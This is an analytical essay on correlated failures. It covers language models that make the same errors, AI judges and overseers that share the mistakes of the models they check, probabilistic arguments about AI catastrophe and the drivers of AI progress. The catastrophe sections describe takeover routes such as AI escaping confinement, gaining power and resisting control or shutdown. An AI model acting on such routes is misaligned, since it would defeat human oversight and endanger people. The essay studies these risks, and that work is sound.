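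The choice of model mattered most. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the predicted gain. The best pairing by this measure, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% with five programs. Mixing languages helped a little, and mixing prompts made almost no difference. But no combination beat the best model alone, since GPT-OSS was fully correct 98% of the time by itself and the most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, was fully correct 97% of the time.

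The team also read roughly 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on totals, such as the dimensions of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it. Programs that fail on different inputs can therefore still reflect the same misconception.

### When two models give the same wrong answer

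Researchers can use multiple-choice tests to compare hundreds of models and see which wrong answer each model chose. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses two public collections of results. Stanford's HELM covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. A leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, covers 349 models and 12,032 questions.

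For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, the models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected from random choice. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models agreed more if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

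Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity over all questions, including those that one or both models got right. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

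Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they would agree 82% of the time. If they agree 91% of the time instead, that is 9 percentage points above 82%, out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Zero means no more agreement than expected from independent models, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version of the measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

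Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models were more similar to each other. They warn that as models improve, people may find it harder to notice mistakes, and a model used to check another's work may be more likely to share them.

Research on models from 2026 mostly shows the same pattern. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examines 15 leading models and then a wider pool of 67, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 15 leading models were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set and on 6 of 200 in a harder set. That is far more often than a standard statistical model predicts from the average correlation between pairs, and the gap remains when only one model per provider is included. An average over pairs can miss a small set of questions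 that every model gets wrong. Those questions matter for a system that needs just one working protection, because it fails only when all its protections fail together. The size of the gap is uncertain because there are so few such questions.

AI models that judge AI output also often make correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine carried about as much information as two independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges picked the better of two responses, and leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42. The correlation among Gemini models was about the same, at 0.40, so using models from different companies did not make errors more independent. Pairing a leading model with an open-weight model lowered the correlation to 0.07. The open-weight model was less capable, however, and combining more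 independent judges did not always give the most accurate majority vote. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three AI models used for forecasting.

The link with capability does not always hold, however. On a second dataset, about safety, the leading judges were hardly more accurate than the openly released ones. The GPT, Claude and Grok judges still shared more errors, but the Gemini judges did not. On Nogueira and colleagues' programming problems, stronger models failed in less similar ways than weaker ones, partly because they avoided simple errors that several weak models made. The twelve models tested did not include the largest of their time, so the trend could differ for those. Older research on human programmers also had mixed results. Littlewood and colleagues found that as programs became more reliable, the benefit of voting tended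 to grow in one experiment and shrink in another.

### What counts as independent?

Each of these studies needs a baseline, an estimate of how often independent models would agree or fail together. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the results depend heavily on the choice of baseline. They define monoculture as models agreeing more than they should, and ask what "should" means in that definition.

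Some baselines use only each model's overall accuracy. Questions differ in difficulty, as program inputs do in the Eckhardt–Lee model, so an analyst who uses such a baseline will find excess agreement even between models that have nothing in common except the test.

Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then uses them to predict the chance of a correct answer. Any agreement beyond those predictions counts as excess. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method can also account for especially tempting wrong options. They reanalysed the two collections Kim and colleagues had used. On HELM, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. On the Hugging Face data, it shrank.

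The HELM result is not conclusive, because the method estimates difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model in the sample shares a weakness, the questions that expose it just look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by starting with OpenAI's models alone, which showed almost no excess agreement with one another. Excess agreement among the OpenAI models appeared as they added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues leave open whether the HELM models share no particular weaknesses or share so many that the sample cannot reveal them.

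A baseline with enough hidden factors can provably explain away any pattern of agreement, so analysts need to justify the factors they include. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates the baseline for each pair of models from the answers of all the other models in its sample. This method avoids assuming that all wrong answers are equally likely, but it could still miss a weakness that the whole sample shares.

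How much this objection matters depends on what one wants to know. Someone who relies on three models to catch an error needs to know how often all three will miss it, whatever the reason. Difficulty then counts as one of the common causes, since the models still miss the error. If that person had planned to multiply the models' overall failure rates, simple independence is the right baseline, because the multiplication assumes it. For this purpose, the objection therefore doesn't undermine the evidence from the joint failures in both missile-program experiments, the small gains from voting on the contest problems, or the questions that all 15 leading models failed.

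The objection is much stronger against claims that models share weaknesses beyond the difficulty of the questions. Kim and colleagues' 60% on HELM does not establish such weaknesses, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Their findings about company and architecture are better evidence. Every pair of models faced the same questions, so difficulty alone does not explain why related models agree more than unrelated ones. The Hugging Face data also support the claim of shared weaknesses. When Jo and colleagues allowed for a second kind of ability, the models fell into two clusters that followed their origins, such as who had contributed them and which family they belonged to, rather than overall accuracy or skill in particular subjects. Difficulty alone also does not explain the larger benefit from mixing models in the programming study.

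The trend that Goel and colleagues report is less certain. They checked whether question difficulty could explain it and found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which supports their result. But the questions that strong models still get wrong are unusual. Some may have misleading wording or a wrong answer in the key, which would make good models "fail" in the same way without any shared weakness.

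### Which cause do they share?

These results could have shared causes such as an ambiguous specification, a problem that is hard for anyone, overlapping training data, or similar training methods. Ambiguity is the easiest to examine. Knight and Leveson used a specification that an earlier experiment had helped to correct, and they judged that none of the common faults came from ambiguity. Ron and colleagues, however, found an ambiguity in two conditions about angles. Some programs compared the angle on the other side of the corner, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the rounded comparisons that the specification requires.

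They also trace most of the failures to weaknesses in the specification, which seems to understate the agents' own mistakes. The condition behind the circle fault tests whether points fit inside a circle, and nothing in it suggests that the circle has to pass through them. Contest problems also have precise specifications, and programs still failed together on them. Correlated failure therefore doesn't require ambiguity, though ambiguity can add to it.

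A direct test would be to give different teams different specifications. Knight and Leveson describe an experiment in which Kelly and Avizienis used three specifications in different notations and still found 21 related faults. But one person had written all three specifications, and nobody tested the failures for independence.

Separating the effects of difficult problems from those of shared training is harder. The students' common faults appeared at both universities, so they did not come from one lecturer's teaching. But Knight and Leveson could not tell whether parts of the problem were difficult in themselves or whether people tend to have the same misconceptions. In language models, shared misconceptions might come from the training data. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that switching vendors changes the training procedure and perhaps the base model, but the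 vendors' data usually still overlap. If models from two companies make the same mistake, the cause could be the problem itself or text that both companies used for training. Ghanem suggests planting marked examples in public sources to see which models pick them up.

Nogueira and colleagues doubt that memorised solutions explain their results, because memorisation should have made the strongest models fail most alike, and the opposite happened. That result does not rule out subtler effects of shared data, such as a tendency across models to use the best-known formula.

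Goel and colleagues found that the rise in similarity was stronger among models with additional training to follow instructions. Their preliminary analysis also suggests that a different architecture may not be enough to make a model's mistakes different. These findings are only hints about the effect of method, because models that differ in method usually differ in data too. The effect of sharing a company is also hard to interpret, because a company's models share both methods and data.

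Jo and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of method from the effect of data, in a side experiment that did not involve language models. They trained 57 small models on the same census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, and the other 17 used two other methods. Once the sample included the other methods, the random forests showed excess agreement with one another. Because all 57 models learned from the same data, the data alone cannot explain the difference. The language-model studies compared companies' existing systems, so they could not hold the data fixed.

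## What do disjunctive arguments for AI catastrophe assume?

Researchers can run dozens of programs on a million inputs and count how often they fail together, but nobody can run that test on AI catastrophes. A reader has to judge how far the routes to catastrophe depend on each other by looking at which premises the arguments share.

### Routes to an AI takeover

Many discussions of AI risk follow a single story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, considers it unwise to focus only on an AI that can dominate the world, because an AI with less power could still cause a catastrophe. The chapter gives alternatives for each part of the story:

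- The AI might gain enough power to dominate the world, or only enough to kill ten million people or more.
- It might wait until it is sure of winning, or act early because a rival AI could act first.
- Its power might come from spare computing hardware that lets it expand suddenly (a hardware overhang), from designing ever faster hardware for itself (a speed explosion), or from repeatedly improving its own design (an intelligence explosion). People might also hand over power gradually, or the AI might excel in one dangerous area, such as cyberwarfare.
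- It might escape. Its owners might also release it for profit, out of misplaced confidence or for criminal ends, or keep it confined but follow all its advice.
- There might be one such AI or many.

To cause a catastrophe, an AI needs a source of power, a way to act freely and a reason to turn against people. Any one alternative within each part is enough, but all three parts are required. Treating every combination of alternatives as an independent route therefore exaggerates the risk. Suppose there are three sources of power and three ways to act freely, each with an independent 20% chance. Each of the nine combinations has a 4% chance, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 31%. The correct figure is 24%, or (1 − 0.8³)², because many of the combinations share a source of power or a way to act freely.

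The routes can also occur together. Sotala (2016) notes in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that an AI which had gradually acquired power might later find a way to become far more powerful. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, expects variants of many AI fears to materialise at once. Adding up the probabilities of such routes would count some futures more than once.

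The table shows which of the takeover routes remain if a premise is false.

| Suppose that | Routes that close | Routes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| No AI can rapidly improve its own design | Intelligence explosion | Hardware overhang, speed explosion, gradual handover, skill in one dangerous area |
| Developers can confine any AI they want to confine | Escape | Deliberate release, control through trusted advice |
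| No single AI can outgrow all the others | Takeover by one AI | Takeover by several AIs, catastrophes short of takeover |
| No AI acts on goals that conflict with people's | Every route in which an AI turns against people | Deliberate misuse by people |
| No AI becomes dangerously skilled in any area | All | None |

The argument therefore holds up well if we are wrong about how an AI would gain power or get free, but much less well if we are wrong about whether AIs will have goals that conflict with ours. A strong government response would also affect several routes at once, since it could restrict commercial release and limit the damage from an escape, though it would do less about criminals.

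### Supposing the other arguments false

The economist Robin Hanson wrote that the main reason to worry about AI now was still the "foom" scenario, in which a single AI improves itself so quickly that it takes over the world. Wei Dai replied in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* with four reasons that do not depend on that scenario. Even if many AIs advance together, people may lose their property rights if AIs become far more capable than they are. Giving an AI human values may require so many resources that aligned AIs never catch up with competitors already in use. AIs' control of the economy may grow too fast for people to solve the problem in time. Superintelligent AIs might also manipulate what people believe and value.

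In an online exchange early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a critic asked Wei Dai how hard it had been to imagine each of a set of disjunctive arguments while supposing the others false. The critic also asked whether the arguments would still persuade if Yudkowsky was wrong about intelligence explosions and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, was wrong about AIs that seek influence. Wei Dai thought they would. Wei Dai reasoned that if Yudkowsky is wrong, there is no intelligence explosion, and if Christiano is wrong, somebody succeeds in building a general AI that tries to do what its users want. Wei Dai had written many of the arguments with that last possibility in mind. The critic accepted this.

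The question is a good test because answering it requires the conditional probabilities that the chain rule needs. But an argument can hold up when the others fail and still depend on a premise they all share. The four reasons for urgency would all be much weaker if aligning AI turned out to be easy and required few resources. They also assume that the work cannot wait. Hanson questioned this in the comments, arguing that people who wait for clearer signs will have more resources and know more. Wei Dai answered that alignment research lacked talented people more than money, and that some of the philosophical problems might take a century to solve.

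The critic also expected people to make serious efforts once the danger became apparent. Wei Dai replied that, to a first approximation, society's response reduces all risks by some constant amount, so a risk that deserves attention before accounting for the response probably still deserves it afterwards. That is a reasonable way to choose which risks to work on. But the response is a common cause affecting every risk, so uncertainty about its strength makes the risks correlated, which matters when estimating the total probability of catastrophe.

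### A list of things that must go right

Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI above 90% within our lifetimes. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Rather than list disasters, Soares lists about fifteen things that have to go right. They fall into three groups:

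- The state of the world has to allow a rescue. For example, there must be a way of using early AGI to prevent disaster, a leading organisation must know of it and have time to carry it out, and governments must not get in the way.
- Researchers have to solve alignment. They need to see every lethal problem far enough ahead, and to do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
- The organisation that builds AGI has to behave well. It must tell real alignment solutions from fake ones, notice warning signs, and avoid splits and leaks that would spread the technology.

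On this account, ruin is disjunctive because survival requires several things to go right, and one serious failure could be enough to prevent it. Soares qualifies this by noting that some of these requirements can compensate for others, so a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run team.

Soares also concedes that the items are correlated through a common cause, humanity's general competence. If humanity can solve one of these problems, that is evidence that it can solve the others. He writes that listing more problems therefore cannot push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. This resembles the limit in the beta-factor model, where adding pumps cannot reduce the risk below that of the shared cause. Soares still expects ruin because he thinks competence is very unlikely, and he cites the American government's response to COVID-19.

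As a rough illustration, suppose survival requires meeting 15 conditions, each with an 80% chance of being met. If they are independent, the chance of meeting all 15 is 3.5%. Now suppose there is a 15% chance that humanity is highly competent, which raises each condition's chance to 98%, and that otherwise each has a chance of just under 77%. Each condition's overall chance is still 80%, but the chance of meeting all 15 rises to about 13%. Survival becomes more than three times as likely, but the chance of ruin falls only from 96.5% to 87%.

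If humanity did become competent, most of the items about organisations and governments would stop being serious obstacles. The remaining items would be mainly technical, such as whether any safe way of using early AGI exists and whether researchers can solve alignment without an AGI to study.

The list omits a premise that Soares treats as nearly certain, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, as a commenter called titotal pointed out. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is poor compared with what is possible. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, supports a similar claim with a disjunctive argument. It argues that AI skilled in science and engineering could have many advantages over people, such as speed or mathematical ability, and that any one of them would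 be enough to outperform humans quickly. But outperforming people in science would not necessarily let an AI defeat them, so each advantage would also have to be enough for that.

### Six conditions for catastrophe

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, starts from conditions for catastrophe instead of conditions for survival. The argument concerns AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power would help them. Carlsmith assigns each condition a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

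| Condition, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
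| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss of humanity's future prospects | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six conditions gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The report calls estimates based on these conditions lower bounds, because such a catastrophe could happen without all six. It also warns that people may underestimate how correlated the conditions are because they find it hard to imagine the earlier ones being true.

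Soares thinks this happened. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that someone trying to sound reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, which pushes the total towards 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares adds that if the first steps come true, some underlying force probably makes the later ones likely too. His own figures for the six steps are 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which give about 69%, and he considers even that too low.

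In his replies to the comments, Carlsmith agrees that hidden correlations matter but thinks some arguments really are conjunctive. He thinks a good argument should turn any factor that drives several premises into a premise of its own, and he suggests a fast, concentrated rise in AI capability and general civilisational incompetence as candidates. But he sees little real-world connection between how hard alignment is and how soon AI arrives. He thinks the link is mainly evidential, because if people like Yudkowsky prove right about one, that is a reason to trust them on the other.

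The conditions about large-scale damage and disempowerment are linked in two opposing ways. Carlsmith says serious failures could lead to product recalls, new laws or global bans, which would make disempowerment less likely. But an AI that can do a trillion dollars of damage may not be far from being able to take over, and Carlsmith says in his reply to Soares that he has considered revising his estimate to reflect that. Soares expects society to waste any warning, as he thinks it did with COVID-19, while Carlsmith points to the reaction to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Whether the 40% for disempowerment is too low or too high depends on which effect is stronger.

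Soares also gives an illustrative conjunctive argument that, to survive, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If these have chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, the probability of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith objects that survival doesn't strictly require all three. If humanity were certain to survive with all three and had a 30% chance otherwise, the figure would be about 46%.

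### Four survival stories

*AI Survival Stories* describes four routes to survival: a technical barrier, a research ban, alignment and oversight. Cappelen and colleagues correctly make each route's probability conditional on the failure of the earlier ones.

Their presentation is less careful than their method. The caption to their table of estimates describes multiplying the chances that the stories succeed, but the figures correctly multiply the chances that they fail. For a pessimist who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance, they put the chance of destruction between roughly 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32% (0.75⁴). They also report that an optimist who gives each story a 90% chance thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as a pessimist who gives each 10% does, but 6,561 is the ratio of the pessimist's chance of destruction to the optimist's. The optimist's chance of survival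 is 99.99% and the pessimist's is 34%, a ratio of about three.

The paper's 6.25% estimate of the chance of destruction assumes that each story has a 50% chance. Grossi lowered only the chance for oversight, but a common cause could affect several stories at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that institutions are competent. Bans, alignment and oversight each succeed 80% of the time if institutions are competent and 20% of the time if they aren't, while the technical barrier has a 50% chance either way. Each story still has a 50% chance overall. But if a ban fails, institutions are probably incompetent, so alignment's chance falls to 32%. If alignment also fails, oversight's chance is about 24%. Under these assumptions, the overall chance of destruction is 13%, about twice the original estimate.

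Cappelen and colleagues nevertheless describe the challenges to the four stories as "structurally independent". Comparing the challenges shows several links between them.

*Technical barriers.* The paper argues that progress is unlikely to stall, since so much talent and money is going into AI. The same commercial interest makes a ban harder, because governments and companies don't want to give up the benefits. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that it can be hard to tell whether research stalled for scientific reasons or for lack of funding and support. But the absence of a purely scientific barrier is much weaker evidence about whether a ban would work.

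The main challenges for a ban are that people disagree about the danger and that AI development is a race. The race also leaves developers with less time and money for alignment and oversight. A ban has to hold for thousands of years, and according to the paper, no such arrangement is likely to be stable.

Much the same doubt about stability applies to alignment. If a company built an AI that had no interest in people and left Earth, developers would go back to work on one they could exploit. The paper also predicts that AIs will compete with people for scarce resources and resist control.

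Oversight depends on fallible steps, such as a person pressing a shutdown button, and survival over thousands of years requires near-perfect reliability. Even if oversight worked, researchers would keep making systems more powerful until it failed.

Developers' drive to build ever more powerful systems therefore makes a ban, alignment and oversight less likely to succeed, and the money behind that drive also makes a technical barrier less likely. Cappelen and colleagues also acknowledge some overlap between the alignment and oversight stories. Fallible steps and the need for near-perfect safety are problems for both, and AIs in conflict with people would be harder to oversee.

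The challenges are independent in the weaker sense that answering one doesn't automatically answer the others. An optimist who showed that a ban was achievable would have said little about whether anyone could align a powerful AI. This weaker independence is enough for the paper to ask optimists to defend their stories one by one, but it doesn't show that the stories' failures are independent events. The paper itself notes that our prospects depend on whether the holes in the layers are independent.

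The stories can also be negatively dependent. In one of the paper's scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Without a disaster to alarm people, nobody bans further research, and a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040. If oversight had failed in a way people survived, a ban would have been more likely. This complicates any estimate for oversight, because the estimate has to assume that no accident led to a lasting ban.

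Routes to disaster can trade off in a similar way. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that preventing some scenarios calls for tighter control of powerful AI, including limits on who can use it, while preventing concentrated power may call for wider distribution. If reducing one risk increases another, the chance of at least one disaster is higher than if the two were independent.

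### One world, two lists

Dependence between routes lowers the risk estimated from a list of routes to disaster and raises the risk estimated from a list of routes to survival, even though both lists can describe the same world. Suppose four conditions each have a 50% chance of going well. The table compares two views of what survival requires. Its middle row uses the same split as before, in which competent institutions raise each chance to 80% and incompetent ones lower it to 20%.

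| Dependence | Chance of survival if all four must go well | Chance of survival if any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.25% | 93.75% |
| Partly dependent | 21% | 79% |
| Fully dependent | 50% | 50% |

If the items on the list are independent, the choice between the two views changes the resulting probability by nearly 90 percentage points, but if they are fully dependent, the choice makes no difference because a single condition decides them all. Someone who believes that humanity's competence decides most of these questions should therefore worry less about how to arrange the list and more about how likely competence is.

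Carlsmith's 5% chance that all six conditions hold is the same claim as a 95% chance that at least one fails, so rewording it doesn't change the probabilities. The important disagreement is about which conditions are sufficient for survival and which are only necessary. Soares's list largely spells out what would have to happen for humanity to survive through alignment. Cappelen and colleagues count alignment as one of four survival stories, but it may itself require many things to go right.

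Combining the lists gives a mixed structure. If alignment has the 13% chance from the 15-condition example, and each of the other three stories has a 50% chance of succeeding when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is about 11%. For it to exceed 90%, as Soares estimates, a technical barrier, a ban and oversight would also have to be almost hopeless. His doubts about human competence are relevant to a ban and oversight, but they give little reason to rule out a technical barrier.

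Conjunctive and disjunctive arguments can also be combined. The argument that a single AI project will cause a catastrophe is conjunctive, because its system must have a motive to take over, its developers must fail to align it, and it must gain access to outside resources and be powerful enough to succeed. But developers will probably build many powerful systems over time, and any one of them could cause a catastrophe, so the argument across all projects is disjunctive. If 20 projects each carried a 5% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 64% if the risks were independent and 5% if they were fully dependent. For projects that use the same alignment methods, it would fall somewhere in between.

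## Are the drivers of AI progress separate routes?

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive often rest on lists of routes too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014) lists programs that borrow principles from the brain, AI derived from mathematical first principles, brute-force search on enormous computers, digital copies of a scanned brain, and biologically enhanced people who would make faster progress in computer science. His short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) had already described several paths to greater intelligence.

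These routes need quite different things. Copying a brain takes very good microscopes but no deep new theory, while the mathematical route takes deep theory and little or no biology, so one could succeed even if the other failed. But the routes are still linked. Bostrom expected work on brain copying to help brain-inspired AI before it produced a faithful copy. He claimed only that several routes should get there "eventually". A list like this is much weaker support for a forecast about a particular year, because a route that needs a century adds nothing to the chance of AGI by 2030.

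In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to AGI's arrival date, in response to Bio Anchors, a 2020 forecast with a median of 2050. He argued that if AGI came within a few years, it might well use methods like those of the time. If it took three decades, researchers would have time to find very different methods, since they are always looking for more efficient ones. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) restates this as a disjunction in which AGI arrives before the 2050s either because deep learning, the training of large neural networks, succeeds quickly or because somebody invents a replacement in the meantime. Alexander thinks events have borne out the first possibility.

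The current version of the argument concerns ways of improving systems that already exist. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers organisation updated in October 2026, names four drivers of recent progress:

- Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and developers adjust it towards whatever worked.
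- Longer thinking, in which a trained model spends more compute on each question.
- Agent tools, the software that gives a model a memory and lets it act, see the results and revise its plan.

80,000 Hours expects all four to keep working until at least 2028 and at least one new driver to appear by 2030.

### What the drivers share

The four drivers build on one another. Reinforcement learning did little for reasoning until pretrained models could sometimes reach a right answer, because before that there were no correct answers to reinforce. Agents also depend on reliable models. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake completes a 20-step task only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time.

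From here on, though, an advance in any one driver would improve today's systems, so the drivers are alternative routes to further progress. Whether they would stall separately depends on what each one requires.

| If this runs short | Drivers it slows | Possible relief |
|---|---|---|
| New text | Pretraining | Solved problems and simulated environments |
| Tasks with checkable answers | Reinforcement learning, including the training of agents | AI models that grade answers |
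| Chips and electricity | All four, though tool design least | New factories and power plants |
| Researchers | All four, and the search for a fifth | AI that does research |
| Investment | All four | Revenue from AI |

Chips are the clearest common cause. One company, TSMC, manufactures all the leading AI chips. So far their number has grown much faster than total chip production, because they have taken over factory capacity once used for phone chips. They now use around half of TSMC's most advanced capacity, so one more doubling would use all of it. Further growth would then require new factories, which need lithography machines to print the circuits. Only ASML makes machines advanced enough for these chips.

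80,000 Hours thinks chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029, even with ASML at maximum output. With chips also improving by 30% a year, AI compute would grow by about 50% a year, down from three- to fivefold a year recently. Electricity could become a limit at about the same time. AI chips are on course to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so a further tenfold expansion would take 40%. This limit is easier to overcome because electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford to pay two or three times as much for it.

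Investors also affect every driver. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argued in 2025 that investors will fund growth in stages, checking the returns from each stage before funding the next. The stages are getting longer. A company can rent hundreds of chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about half a year, but a large data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. The longer waits delay that to about 2035.

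Builders can sometimes beat these estimates. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, though one to two years is typical. Epoch AI also notes that a company can keep its training runs growing for another year or two by giving them a larger share of its compute.

80,000 Hours concludes that either AI becomes good enough by about 2030 to sustain its own progress, or progress slows markedly. Very roughly, it gives a 40% chance to transformative AI in the next few years, 30% to a slower arrival before 2036, and 30% to everything else. This conclusion only makes sense if the drivers of progress are correlated. If the four drivers were independent, they would probably run out at different times, and progress would taper off as they did. 80,000 Hours expects a decisive period around 2028–2032 because compute, money and the supply of researchers all come under strain then.

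Some shared causes would act faster. An invasion of Taiwan would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories and cut off the supply of new AI chips, though companies could keep using the chips they had already installed. A deep recession or a regulatory crackdown would also slow every driver at the same time.

The drivers could also share a difficulty unrelated to resources. Much office work takes months, depends on knowing an organisation well and produces results that are hard to check quickly. Such work is missing from pretraining text and is hard to practise through reinforcement learning. If this is the work that today's AI must master to become AGI, all four drivers could keep advancing without producing AGI. 80,000 Hours considers this the strongest case against AGI by 2030, but replies that the evaluation group METR has found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its tests.

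### Replacing text with compute

Reinforcement learning has already eased one shortage, that of training text. By 2024 many people thought that ever-larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains, and a lack of text might have stopped the runs from growing. With reinforcement learning, developers can give a model 100,000 maths problems, keep only the solutions that reach the right answer, and train the next model on those. The new model can solve harder problems, and its solutions become the next batch of training material. A separate check decides which solutions to keep, so the process isn't circular. The material is also better than most text on the internet, since it contains every step of the reasoning and an answer known to be correct.

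The model has to generate all those attempts, so producing the new material takes compute. Progress now depends less on the supply of text and more on the supply of chips. Where answers are hard to check, as in business strategy, the method still gives some signal, but it takes longer and uses more compute.

Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024, so developers could expand it quickly by moving chips from other work. It now uses the majority, so they cannot repeat the rapid growth of the first two years. 80,000 Hours expects it to grow only as fast as total training compute.

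### If compute growth halves

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a simple model of the dependence on compute. The model forecasts an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task the AI can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate.

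Research compute has two parts. Training compute, C, goes into building models, and experimental compute, E, goes into testing ideas. Better algorithms make training compute go further, so the model treats them as a multiplier, A. Time horizon, Y, depends on the product of the two through some function F:

Y = F(A × C)

Experiments improve the algorithms, but good ideas get harder to find as A rises:

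rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. The growth rate can hold steady only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, which means that in the long run

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

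On this account, algorithmic progress has no momentum of its own. If experimental compute stopped growing, improvements would come more and more slowly.

The last step connects A × C to the time horizon. Since horizons and compute both grew at constant rates, Whitfill and colleagues infer that F is a power law, in which every doubling of A × C multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of research compute, then

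growth rate of Y = constant × growth rate of research compute

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. For example, if research compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, a horizon that had been doubling every seven months would double every 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They project that AI will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, whereas the earlier trend would suggest 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay relative to the trend is seven years. It is longer because AI starts from shorter tasks at that success rate, so more of the growth needed to reach month-long tasks happens after compute slows.

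Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of openly released models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but hardly at all in method. With a separate starting level for each combination of family and test, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in time horizon. They don't treat this as decisive, because it comes from only two families and the line flattens a little at the top. If the flattening is real, a slowdown would delay AI's ability to do week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

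A larger weakness is that many things about AI companies grew steadily between 2019 and 2025, including staff and budgets, so the data alone cannot show that compute was the cause. That claim depends on the equations. When Whitfill and colleagues included human researchers as a second input, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45%, provided that hiring continued as before. They point out that hiring might well slow too, because the same investment pays for staff and chips.

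The model excludes a software-only feedback loop, in which automated researchers improve AI so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute limits algorithmic progress and that labour, human or artificial, does not. Their forecasts apply only until such a loop begins, if it ever does.

### Faster progress without faster compute growth

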